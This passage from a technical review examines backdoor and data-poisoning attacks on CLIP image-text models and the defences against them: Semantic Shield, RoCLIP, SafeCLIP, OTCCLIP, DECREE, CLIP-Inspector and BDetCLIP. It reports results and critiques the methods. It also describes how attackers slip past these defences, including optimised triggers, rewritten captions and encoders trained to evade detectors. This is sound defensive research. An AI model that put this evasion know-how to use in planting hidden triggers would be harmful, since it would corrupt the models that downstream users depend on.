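| Contrastive + alignment | 9.0 | 25.39 | 4.56 | 54.45 |
| Contrastive + attention | 4.20 | 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Weighted + alignment | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 3.10 |
| Weighted + attention (final method) | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.23 |
| Weighted + attention + alignment | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.9 |

The weight on each pair seems to matter most. Adding it to the version with the alignment loss lowers the result for coarsened colours from 25.39% to 0.8%, and for dogs-to-boats with two links from 54.45% to 3.10%. With the weight included, replacing the alignment loss with the attention penalty improves these results by about one percentage point or less.

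Even without the weight, the attention penalty nearly always keeps target captions out of first place, but it often leaves them in the top ten. For coarsened colours, Hit@1 falls to zero, while a target caption still appears in the top ten for 36.21% of the images. For dogs-to-boats with two links, Hit@1 is 0.63% and Hit@10 is 69.42%. Adding the weight lowers the two Hit@10 rates to 0% and 6.45%.

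Semantic Shield scores how well each image-text pair matches and gives suspicious pairs less weight in training instead of deleting them. The model therefore still learns something from legitimate pairs that score badly, such as charts. If this weighting provides most of the protection, Semantic Shield is closer to a filter than its name and diagrams suggest.

Ishmam and Thomas didn't test the weighted loss on its own, without the alignment loss or the attention penalty. They also didn't test a weight based on plain image-caption similarity, which needs no knowledge elements. Without that second test, it's hard to know how much of the protection comes from fine-grained knowledge and how much any reasonable measure of mismatch would provide.

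The smaller attacks on COCO also suggest that the weights on poisoned pairs were very close to zero, or perhaps negative, which the formula allows and which would push the false caption away from the image. If about six poisoned pairs are nearly as effective as 60, making each pair count for a third, as in the worked batch, shouldn't stop the attack, and even a tenth might not be enough. This reasoning is rough, because giving 60 pairs a tenth of the weight isn't quite the same as using six pairs. A plot of the weights for clean and poisoned pairs would show this directly, but the paper doesn't include one.

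Longer training made the defence more effective. Hit@k for the three backdoors was still as high as roughly 20% to 25% at the tenth epoch, and it fell towards its final value by the thirtieth. A defender who stops early to save computing time could be left with a partly working backdoor. The defence adds little computation per step, since the text encoder processes the batch's elements only once. Ishmam and Thomas report that training takes about as long with the defence as without it.

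### Problems with the printed method

Anyone implementing Semantic Shield from the printed formulas would run into problems, and the likely corrections don't solve all of them. The preprint gives an address for the code, which is a better guide to what Ishmam and Thomas ran.

#### The score doesn't identify patches

The corrected score adds up an element's similarity to every patch. Adding dot products is the same as adding the patch embeddings first and taking one dot product:

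$$\sum_{p=1}^{n}v_p\cdot k_q=\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}v_p\Big)\cdot k_q$$

The score therefore depends only on the sum of the patch embeddings. Two images can have the same score even if the element matches one patch strongly in the first and every patch weakly in the second. This is good enough for weighting a whole pair, but the attention penalty requires a separate score for each patch to determine which patches to ignore. This could be the patch's highest similarity to any element, as in the worked batch. The penalty as printed has no patch index.

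#### The penalty can push the wrong way

Suppose the penalty does apply to each patch separately. For one attention weight $\alpha$ and one similarity $s$, using the same $s$ for the maximum and the minimum, the penalty is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\alpha s)-(1-\alpha)\log\left(1-\sigma(\alpha s)\right)$$

With $s=0.3$, this penalty is 0.693 when the patch gets no attention, 0.713 when it gets a quarter of the total, and 0.554 when it gets all of it. The penalty starts to fall only when the patch's share rises above about a quarter. ViT-B/16 divides an image of the usual size into 196 patches, so the average attention weight is about 0.005. At that level, training lowers the penalty by taking attention away from patches that match an element, which is the opposite of what Ishmam and Thomas intend.

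The attention maps do show the intended effect. The backdoored model concentrates on the corner with the trigger, while the defended model ignores it. For the two faint triggers, the backdoored model's attention spreads over the whole image, while the defended model's stays on the expected regions. The maps cover only a few selected images, but together with the results they suggest that the code computes something different from the printed penalty.

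#### It is unclear how the model learns the alignment

The attention penalty and the weights are useful only if the model embeds patches close to the elements they show. The alignment loss trains the model to do this, but the final objective omits that loss, and adding it back makes the results slightly worse. Ishmam and Thomas attribute the decline to patches that don't match any element.

Training may have started with the alignment loss and switched to the final objective afterwards. The paper describes the model as learning the alignment first and using it later, but gives no schedule, and the 30 epochs could cover one stage or both. Alternatively, the attention penalty could teach the alignment, since it also contains the similarity scores. But the penalty replaces the label $y_i^c$ with an attention weight, so nothing in it identifies which list belongs to which image.

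The weights create a similar difficulty. If the training program can change $\lambda_i$, the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink every weight by matching patches to elements less well. The program presumably holds the weights fixed while it updates the model, although this isn't stated in the paper.

### Conditions that may have helped the defence

On COCO, the labels $y_i^c$ are the annotators' object labels. Ishmam and Thomas don't specify what happened to these labels when they replaced a dog's caption with one about a boat. If the image kept its "dog" label, the defence had a trustworthy label for every poisoned image, which a web dataset doesn't provide. A defender with such labels could delete the captions that contradict them. If the label changed to "boat", the test was closer to real conditions.

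The Flickr30k results make this less worrying. In that dataset, the elements for a poisoned pair come from the false caption, and the defence worked about as well. Flickr30k is therefore the better evidence for anyone planning to use the method on scraped data.

Both tests started from an image encoder that already recognised objects. CLIP models usually learn from web pairs from scratch, so at first their patch embeddings are meaningless and the alignment scores are close to random. The model might learn the trigger before the scores become useful. Training a model from scratch on a few million pairs, as Carlini and Terzis did, would test this.

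The trigger's position could also matter. Ishmam and Thomas base part of their argument on triggers in random places, but every visible patch in their example images is in the bottom right corner. The corner of a photograph usually shows background such as grass, water or floor, so a trigger there covers similar content across images. A 16 × 16 square in the corner of a resized image also fills exactly one of the model's image patches, whereas a square in a random place usually overlaps four. With a corner trigger, the penalty therefore has to suppress only one patch, which contains none of the original image. The paper doesn't specify which placement the main results used, so the defence may be weaker against a trigger whose position varies.

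### Attacks it has not faced

All the attacks in these tests use false captions. In a label-consistent attack, where the captions are true, each poisoned pair gets its full weight, so only the attention penalty can stop the model from learning the trigger. A false caption would also raise a pair's weight if the picture showed details from the caption, which may sometimes happen by accident. For example, in the paper's diagram, the elements for "a boat floating outside" include green grass, which many photographs of dogs would match.

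Optimised triggers such as BadCLIP's could be harder to defend against if the region under the trigger matches the target's elements, though this is an inference, not a test result. Suppose the square in the worked batch were optimised to have a similarity of 0.50 with "water" instead of 0.02. Multiplying attention by alignment would raise the square's share from 55% to 82%, so the defence would direct the model towards the trigger. The pair's weight would also rise from 0.10 to 0.16, although a single patch among 196 would change it much less.

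Ishmam and Thomas assume an attacker who doesn't know the model's design, which makes a close match less likely. But anyone can download a public CLIP model and optimise a trigger on it. Consistent with this concern, *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* counts BadCLIP among the attacks that are harder to defend against because their triggers align with the model's features.

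No one seems to have independently replicated Semantic Shield, so the near-zero success rates still rest on one team's experiments with two small datasets. Later work cites it, including *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026), which proposes a different defence for generative models.

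## Replacing or withholding captions during training

Semantic Shield trains on every pair but gives the suspicious ones less weight. A defender can also replace an image's recorded caption, or wait to match the image with its caption until the pair looks trustworthy. RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP do this using only the training data and the model being trained, without a language model or a list of expected details. Their results therefore give some idea of how much protection is possible without outside knowledge.

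### RoCLIP: borrowing a caption from a pool

In every third epoch, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with one from a pool of random captions, about 2% of the dataset. It picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. A dog photograph with a boat caption will usually get a caption about dogs or something unrelated. Captions from each new batch replace the oldest ones in the pool. RoCLIP also randomly crops, flips and recolours the images and replaces or deletes words in the captions.

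*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* tests this on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack gave each of 16 target images 50 false captions. An undefended model misclassified 15 of the 16 as the attacker intended, while a model trained with RoCLIP misclassified two. The success rate of a patch backdoor with 150 poisoned pairs fell from 78% to 0%. Re-pairing images and captions every second epoch instead of every third kept the targeted attack's success rate at 12.5% even when 1% of the data was poisoned, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.3%, compared with 34.9% without a defence.

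Much of the protection may come from the random alterations. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, alterations without the pool cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and that of the patch backdoor from 42.3% to 0.33%. Adding the pool brought both rates to zero but lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings, from 72.9% to 67.1%.

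### SafeCLIP: matching only the pairs that look safe

The same three researchers, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, proposed SafeCLIP, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2024. It leaves the captions alone and delays matching most of them with their images:

1. For five epochs, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. Dog photographs move towards other dog photographs, and boat captions towards other boat captions. A false pair does no harm because training never compares its image with its caption.
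2. The program applies the contrastive loss once to all pairs, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This brings large groups of matching images and captions slightly closer together but barely affects the false pairs.
3. It fits two bell curves to the image-caption similarities. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set.
4. From then on, only the safe set trains with the contrastive loss. The other images and captions continue to train separately. After each epoch, the program recalculates the similarities and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

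The safe set starts with 11.4% of the million-pair dataset. In a longer run of 64 epochs, it grew to 80%, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet reached 12.6%, compared with 9.6% for the undefended model.

With 0.05% to 0.15% of the data poisoned, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning on Conceptual Captions from 93.75% to 0%, and no backdoor there succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. The highest attack success rate on any dataset was 5%, on Visual Genome (photographs with descriptions of their regions), for a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern.

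SafeCLIP also cut the success rate of the label-consistent attack, in which the captions are true, from 71% to 0% on the million-pair dataset. Its random changes to images and captions may explain more of this result than its safe set does. In a related test with triggered images and true captions, the safe set excluded 94.5% of the triggered images, but it also excluded about 89% of all pairs.

### OTCCLIP: comparing patches with words

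RoCLIP and SafeCLIP compare one embedding of the whole image with one embedding of the whole caption. Zhang and colleagues argue that this misses details. Their method, OTCCLIP, presented at a language-processing conference in November 2025, keeps RoCLIP's re-pairing but compares parts of the image with words. The image encoder is a ResNet-50, so these parts, which the paper calls "patches", are positions in its feature grid, not the image squares used by a vision transformer.

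#### Matching as a transport problem

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are the image's $n$ patches, each holding a share $1/n$, and the destinations are the caption's $m$ words, each of which must receive $1/m$. With $S_{uv}$ for the similarity between patch $u$ and word $v$, the cost of moving one unit between them is

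$$C_{uv}=1-S_{uv}$$

A transport plan $T$ is a table in which $T_{uv}$ is the amount moved from patch $u$ to word $v$. No entry can be negative, each row must add up to $1/n$, and each column must add up to $1/m$. The matching cost is the lowest possible value of $\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}$, and OTCCLIP's matching score is one minus this cost.

Finding the exact plan is slow. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem much faster to solve by adding a term that favours spread-out plans:

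$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}-\frac{1}{\lambda}h(T)\qquad\text{with}\qquad h(T)=-\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\log T_{uv}$$

The entropy $h(T)$ is highest when every patch sends some mass to every word. Decreasing $\lambda$ makes the plan more even and moves it further from the exact one. The solution always has the form $T_{uv}=a_u\,e^{-\lambda C_{uv}}\,b_v$, so the Sinkhorn iterations can find it by starting with the table of values $e^{-\lambda C_{uv}}$ and rescaling its rows and columns in turn until they have the required sums.

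In the OTCCLIP paper, the entropy term is $+\lambda H(T)$, which would penalise spread-out plans if $H$ has its usual meaning. According to the text, a larger $\lambda$ brings the result closer to the exact one, which fits Cuturi's formula but not the printed one. The pseudocode starts from the exponential of the negative cost, as Cuturi's does, so the error is probably only in the notation.

#### An example with two patches and two words

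Suppose a dog photograph has two patches, one showing fur and the other soil. These are invented similarities with the words of two captions:

| Patch | "dog" | "dirt" | "boat" | "harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Soil | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each patch sends 0.5 and each word receives 0.5, so a single number determines the whole plan. If fur sends $a$ to "dog", it must send $0.5-a$ to "dirt", and soil must do the reverse. The total cost for the honest caption is

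$$0.2a+0.8(0.5-a)+0.7(0.5-a)+0.3a=0.75-a$$

The cost is lowest, at 0.25, when $a=0.5$ and fur goes entirely to "dog" and soil entirely to "dirt". This gives a score of 0.75. For the boat caption, the same calculation gives a cost of $0.9-0.2a$, so the best score is only 0.20.

With the entropy term and $\lambda=5$, the starting table for the honest caption has 0.368 and 0.018 in the fur row, and 0.030 and 0.223 in the soil row. After rescaling, a mass of 0.462 moves from fur to "dog" and 0.038 from fur to "dirt". The transport cost rises slightly to 0.288.

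A simpler method would average the patch embeddings, average the word embeddings and compare the two averages. If we ignore the rescaling to length one, this gives the mean of the four patch-word similarities. The next table adds a vague caption, "outdoor scene", in which each word has a similarity of 0.5 with each patch.

| Caption | Mean similarity | Exact transport score | Transport score at λ = 5 |
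|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dirt | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| outdoor, scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| boat, harbour | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Both methods easily reject the boat caption, but only the transport score ranks the specific caption above the vague one. In this example, the finer comparison helps more with choosing a good replacement caption than with spotting the false one.

Every word must receive its share of the image patches, so a false word counts against a caption even when the other words are true. The same rule also penalizes accurate captions that leave out part of the picture, because the background patches must still be assigned to some word.

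#### Re-pairing and the three losses

In every second epoch, the program scores each image against a pool of 10,000 captions and pairs it with the best match. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{c}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{IM}+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{SM}$$

The first term is the ordinary contrastive loss on the new pairs. The second is the alignment loss between modalities, which is the transport cost between an image's patches and the words of its new caption. Lowering this cost mostly pulls words towards patches they already resemble, because the transport plan assigns little weight to poor matches.

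The third term, the alignment loss within each modality, is the transport cost of matching an image's patches to themselves and a caption's words to themselves. It is meant to preserve distinctions such as which of several tyres is at the front right of a car, but the printed formula may not do this. Matching every patch to itself has zero transport cost, so the loss has an effect only because the entropy term spreads out the transport plan. Lowering the loss would then tend to make similar patches more alike.

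In the remaining epochs, the pseudocode omits both the re-pairing and the third term. The false captions therefore still affect the model about half the time.

#### Attack success and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch for 32 epochs on COCO, Visual Genome and a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. These are the attack success rates on Conceptual Captions, as percentages:

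| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Visible patch | 93.25 | 11.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 71.0 | 5.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint pattern | 99.30 | 23.71 | 5.47 | 0.3 |
| Slight warp | 97.42 | 26.27 | 3.43 | 0 |

OTCCLIP's only other result above zero was 6.25% for targeted poisoning on COCO, which is probably one image out of 16. Its largest advantage over SafeCLIP was against the faint pattern on COCO, where 36.67% of attacks still succeeded against SafeCLIP.

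The poisoning rates behind these results are uncertain. One passage gives 0.05% for targeted poisoning on every dataset. Another gives 0.5% for targeted poisoning; for backdoors, it gives 5% on COCO and Visual Genome and 0.5% on Conceptual Captions. The undefended model's success rate for a visible patch on COCO is 31.0%, the same as in *Better Safe than Sorry*, which used a poisoning rate of 0.05%. A rate of 5% is a hundred times higher and would probably have produced a different result.

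Accuracy on ordinary images was as follows, with averages over ten test sets:

| Method | ImageNet, zero-shot | Average, zero-shot | Average, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.60% | 10.35% | 48.75% |
| RoCLIP | 6.63% | 9.29% | 54.68% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.87% | 11.75% | 51.32% |
| OTCCLIP | 10.50% | 13.11% | 56.73% |

OTCCLIP has the best averages, but the comparison is not well controlled. The figures for RoCLIP and the undefended model match those in RoCLIP's paper, where training lasted 24 epochs with batches twice as large. Nearly all of OTCCLIP's zero-shot gain over the undefended model comes from the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 test sets.

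Zhang and colleagues attribute SafeCLIP's lower accuracy to the clean data it sets aside, which they put at more than 70% when the poisoning rate is 0.5%. The figure is plausible but mostly reflects SafeCLIP's design. By Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman's own count, at least 82% of the data starts outside the safe set even at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, and much of it enters later. The more serious problem at 0.5%, which they acknowledge, is that the warm-up no longer separates most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

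#### Ablations, an adaptive attack and cost

The most useful ablation replaces transport matching with ordinary CLIP similarity and keeps the alignment losses. Targeted poisoning then succeeds 12.5% of the time instead of 0%, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy falls from 10.50% to 8.60%. This is direct evidence that comparing patches with words helps, though the difference in poisoning success may amount to two images. Poisoning success stays at 0% when either alignment loss is removed. Removing the loss between modalities lowers ImageNet accuracy to 9.70%, while removing the loss within modalities raises it slightly to 10.63% but lowers linear-probe accuracy by two points.

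An adaptive attacker can optimise the trigger to lower the transport cost between the image and its false caption. Zhang and colleagues report that this attack succeeded 0% of the time on COCO and Visual Genome. They don't give its success rate against an undefended model, so it may have failed because the optimised trigger was weak, not because the defence worked.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Sinkhorn iterations add computation and could become a bottleneck on large datasets. With a million images and a pool of 10,000 captions, each re-pairing epoch involves 10 billion transport problems. They measured an average of 2 hours 7 minutes per epoch for OTCCLIP, 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes for SafeCLIP. The SafeCLIP figure is hard to reconcile with *Better Safe than Sorry*, which reports that a SafeCLIP epoch takes about as long as an ordinary CLIP epoch.

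### Using the model in training as the judge

All three methods are partly circular. They protect the model from false pairs by using how close it already places images and captions, which false pairs can distort. If the model has learned to place images of dogs with the trigger near boat captions, the closest caption in the pool will be about a boat, and re-pairing will reinforce the attack.

The methods therefore depend on judging pairs before the model has learned much from the false ones. RoCLIP's paper includes a test that shows how short this period is. After one epoch of ordinary training, the researchers used the model's own similarities as a filter, and set the threshold with full knowledge of which pairs were poisoned. This is the share of clean pairs they had to discard to remove 95% of the poisoned ones:

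| Poisoning rate | Clean pairs discarded |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 97.1% |

At the two higher rates, the model rated nearly every clean pair less trustworthy than some of the poisoned pairs the filter was supposed to remove.

SafeCLIP reduces the circularity by first training on images and captions separately, since a false pairing can't affect that stage. But the model also needs some training on image-caption pairs before its similarities are informative. With no contrastive epoch in the warm-up, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set, about what random selection would give. With one epoch at a low learning rate the share was 0.09%, and with two it was 6.8%. A defender therefore has to stop at the right moment without knowing which pairs are poisoned. One epoch worked on all the datasets Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried, but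 the largest had only 3 million pairs.

An attacker can also make the false captions more effective. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports bypassing both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP by selecting and rewriting captions so that even their background details fit the target class.

### Trusting an outside model instead

An outside model doesn't train on the suspect pairs, so it doesn't get worse at judging them as the attack grows. In the CASCADE tests, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a separately trained CLIP model had to flag 46% of the clean pairs to catch every poisoned one. That is a high false-positive rate, but much lower than the 97% in the table above, although the attacks and datasets differ.

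Adding a language model gives a defense only limited independence from the model being trained. In Semantic Shield, Vicuna supplies the list of details, but the defense still uses the model being trained to check whether the image shows them. This circularity is weaker than in RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP because Semantic Shield starts with a pretrained image encoder and they did not. To avoid the circularity altogether, a defender needs an outside model that also processes the image, as VDC's does.

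Such a model may also fail to detect a false pair that is plausible. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) describes an attack on fashion search in which the trigger is a common word and the attacker's target is related to it. A pretrained CLIP model's scores for clean and poisoned pairs largely overlapped.

The standard attacks have near-zero success rates against SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP at moderate poisoning rates, which suggests that outside knowledge isn't necessary in that setting. It is probably most useful at the start of training, when the model's own similarities are least reliable. A defender could use an outside model to choose SafeCLIP's first safe set, then run the rest of the method unchanged. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman suggest using a small collection of clean pairs in a similar way, and they expect this would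 let SafeCLIP withstand much higher poisoning rates.

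## Checking a downloaded model and the images it receives

Someone who downloads a finished model can test it for a backdoor before using it and then test each incoming image for a trigger, but they can't filter the model's training pairs or change how it learns from them. An image detector will flag a few odd photographs even if the model is clean, so a flagged image doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Both tests look for triggers, so neither is designed to find targeted poisoning.

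### Searching for an unknown trigger

Many tests of finished models use trigger inversion. The defender runs an optimiser on some clean images to find one small change that, when added to all of them, makes the model treat them alike or assign them to the same class. In a backdoored model the attacker has already created such a shortcut, so the search should succeed with a smaller change or in fewer steps. The change it finds doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger.

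Even in a clean model, an optimiser with enough freedom can find a pattern that pushes most images into almost any class. The defender therefore has to judge whether the search was suspiciously easy.

### DECREE: testing an image encoder

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, introduced DECREE, a detector that needs no labels or class names. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives images with the trigger very similar embeddings. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to random images raised their average cosine similarity from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

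DECREE searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$$

The optimiser makes the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity between the altered images above 0.99. DECREE flags the encoder if the resulting trigger takes up less than 10% of the largest possible size. (The paper's own formula defines $m$ as the part of the pixel that stays, but still minimises it, which would make the trigger larger.)

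This test caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All three misses were among the 36 CLIP encoders backdoored with false captions. Feng and colleagues suggest that using several different captions for one target makes the cluster looser. They included only backdoors above a minimum strength, so the results don't cover weak ones. The test took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

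An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to spread out its embeddings of triggered images. In one trial, this raised the size of the recovered trigger to 14%, enough for the encoder to pass the check, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

Later results are mixed. Feng and colleagues warn that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole image. But *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that the recovered triggers were about a tenth the size of those from a clean CLIP model for patch, faint-pattern and warping triggers. *BadCLIP++* reports lower detection rates for DECREE and two other detectors, MM-BD (which looks for abnormal model behaviour) and SEER (which searches for a target text and an image trigger together). The table shows the percentage of models flagged.

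| Model | DECREE | MM-BD | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Visible patch | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Faint pattern | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Slight warp | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| BadCLIP++ | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Every rate is a multiple of 10, which suggests about ten models per attack, so small differences mean little. Still, a negative result from any of these detectors is clearly weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the attacker may have used an optimised trigger.

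*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so a developer who plans to fine-tune a downloaded encoder should probably test it again afterwards.

### CLIP-Inspector: testing a prompt-tuned model

DECREE checks only the image encoder, but a backdoor can be elsewhere. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) consider a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes by prompt tuning. In the version they study, both encoders stay frozen, and a small extra network turns each image into a few tokens that become part of the text prompt. A dishonest provider can train this network to respond to a trigger. The trigger hardly changes the image's embedding, but it shifts the text embeddings so that the attacker's class matches the image best. The prompt-learning BadCLIP attack by Bai and colleagues works this way.

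#### The search and the score

The defender needs the model's weights, a list of candidate target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of those classes. For each class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of images and $s_c$ is the similarity to class $c$. The loss is low when class $c$ beats its closest rival by a wide margin. The steps are:

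1. Start from random noise and adjust $\delta$ about 32 times. No pixel value may change by more than 4 on the scale of 0 to 255, so the change stays nearly invisible.
2. Add the finished perturbation to other images and record the share that the model assigns to class $c$. Also record the average loss during the search.
3. Convert both numbers to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a class is from the average of all the classes. Subtract the loss z-score from the success z-score.
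4. Standardise these differences in the same way, and flag the model if the highest is at least 2. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

The short search keeps the optimiser from finding a shortcut for every class. These are the success rates of the recovered perturbations for models trained on Caltech-101, a collection of images in 101 object categories:

| Model | Attacker's class | Highest other class |
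|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | 94.7% | 28.5% |
| Faint pattern | 99.0% | 26.3% |
| Slight warp | 73.3% | 22.7% |

For the clean model, the first column refers to the class that the attacks targeted. Neural Cleanse, an older method, searches until it finds a working trigger for nearly every class, then compares the triggers' sizes. Its trigger succeeded 99.6% of the time on the clean model, so a defender couldn't tell from the success rate alone whether a model had a backdoor. The method also favours triggers that change few pixels, which doesn't suit attacks that faintly change the whole image.

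#### Results

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones, for a reported accuracy of 94%. Flagging every model would have given 80%, so the AUROC is more informative. CLIP-Inspector's AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, another inversion method.

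The three errors were on datasets of aircraft models, textures and satellite images, where the prompt-tuned models were also least accurate on new classes. If a model can't reliably tell two kinds of aircraft apart, a small change to the images may make it mistake one kind for the other, even if it has no backdoor.

CLIP-Inspector also identified the target in three models with a backdoor in the image encoder instead of the extra network. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The recovered perturbations can also help repair a model.

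#### Limits

The candidate list always included the attacker's class, but a real defender has to search every class that the attacker might have chosen. Searching 50 classes took less than an hour on an A100 GPU, so searching ImageNet's 1,000 could take up to 20 hours. A search engine that accepts any text has no complete list of classes to search.

The threshold of 2 is also hard to justify in general. If a clean model's 50 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 about 68% of the time. Only one clean model in ten had a score that high here, but another dataset might behave differently. It is also unclear which score the threshold applies to. Some of the printed scores exceed 13, but a score standardised over 50 classes can't exceed 7, so the printed scores were probably calculated before the second standardisation. Jindal and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold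 on a few clean and backdoored models, which seems necessary.

They also tried an adaptive attack that trains the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger. This lowered the attack's average success rate from 99% to 64%, and by their count CLIP-Inspector still caught eight of the ten models. They classed one of the other two as a miss because its recovered perturbation worked on fewer than half of the images. The texture model's perturbation worked on only 32%, so by the same rule it would also be a miss, and the count would drop to seven.

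CLIP-Inspector was tested on the "BadCLIP" attack by Bai and colleagues, not the one by Liang and colleagues. The optimised patch in the Liang attack could be harder to find, because CLIP-Inspector searches only for faint changes to the image. When Wang and colleagues tested a model with the Liang backdoor, a whole-image perturbation barely moved the model towards the attacker's class.

### BDetCLIP: testing each image

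BDetCLIP, the detector by Niu and colleagues, needs only the embeddings a model produces for images and texts, not its weights. For each class, it compares the image with the accurate descriptions and with one altered text, the class name followed by an unrelated sentence. A clean image's similarity should fall when the altered text replaces the descriptions, because the new text doesn't describe the image's colours, parts and shapes. The similarity should fall less for a triggered image, because the trigger determines most of its embedding and has little to do with those details.

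With $\bar a_j$ for the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class $j$, and $r_j$ for the embedding of the altered text, the score is

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j}\left[s(x,\bar a_j)-s(x,r_j)\right]$$

The sum covers every class because the defender doesn't know what the image shows. BDetCLIP flags the image if the score is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

#### A clean and a triggered photograph

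Suppose the model chooses between dogs, boats and cakes. Someone submits a photograph of a dog, then the same photograph with the attacker's square in the corner. Each cell shows the image's similarity to the accurate descriptions minus its similarity to the altered text, using invented numbers.

| Class | Clean photograph | With the square |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.12 − 0.11 = 0.01 |
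| Boat | 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05 | 0.29 − 0.27 = 0.02 |
| Cake | 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.00 |
| Score | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The square makes the model classify the dog as a boat, but the image matches a detailed description of a boat hardly better than it matches the word "boat" followed by a sentence about a city street.

The defender sets the threshold by scoring some images known to be clean and taking the lowest score. If five such images score 0.21, 0.17, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09, the threshold is 0.09. BDetCLIP then accepts the clean photograph and flags the triggered one.

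#### What the score measures

Each similarity is a dot product with the same image embedding $v$, so the whole sum reduces to one dot product:

$$\Omega(x)=v\cdot d\qquad\text{with}\qquad d=\sum_j\left(\frac{\bar a_j}{\lVert\bar a_j\rVert}-r_j\right)$$

The vector $d$ is the same for every image, so the defender can compute it once. Each check then takes almost no computation beyond embedding the image.

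This also means that an image's true class has no special role. On ImageNet it contributes one of 1,000 terms, so the score mostly measures how an image responds to descriptive text in general. The results for individual classes fit this. In a model with a patch backdoor aimed at "ant", replacing the descriptions with altered texts lowered accuracy on clean images from 48% to 29%, while the attack's success rate stayed at 82% to 84%, as Niu and colleagues expect. But when the attacker had used true captions, the same replacement cut the success rate from 75% to 12%, and BDetCLIP still had an AUROC of 0.979.

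### How well BDetCLIP separates images

Niu and colleagues mostly tested CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They fine-tuned these models on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The triggers were a visible patch and a faint pattern. For ImageNet, they also tried each trigger with true captions. In the main tests, 30% of the images carried a trigger. Raising the share to 50% or 70% on ImageNet barely changed BDetCLIP's AUROC.

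They compared BDetCLIP with three detectors that alter the image instead of the text. STRIP overlays other images and checks whether the prediction changes, SCALE-UP amplifies the pixel values, and TeCo applies corruptions such as blur and fog. These are average AUROCs over the attacks in each setting:

| Dataset and attacker's class | BDetCLIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ant | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.716 | 0.421 |
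| ImageNet, banana | 0.946 | 0.890 | 0.743 | 0.459 |
| ImageNet, basketball | 0.975 | 0.881 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Food-101, baklava | 0.959 | 0.892 | 0.720 | 0.569 |
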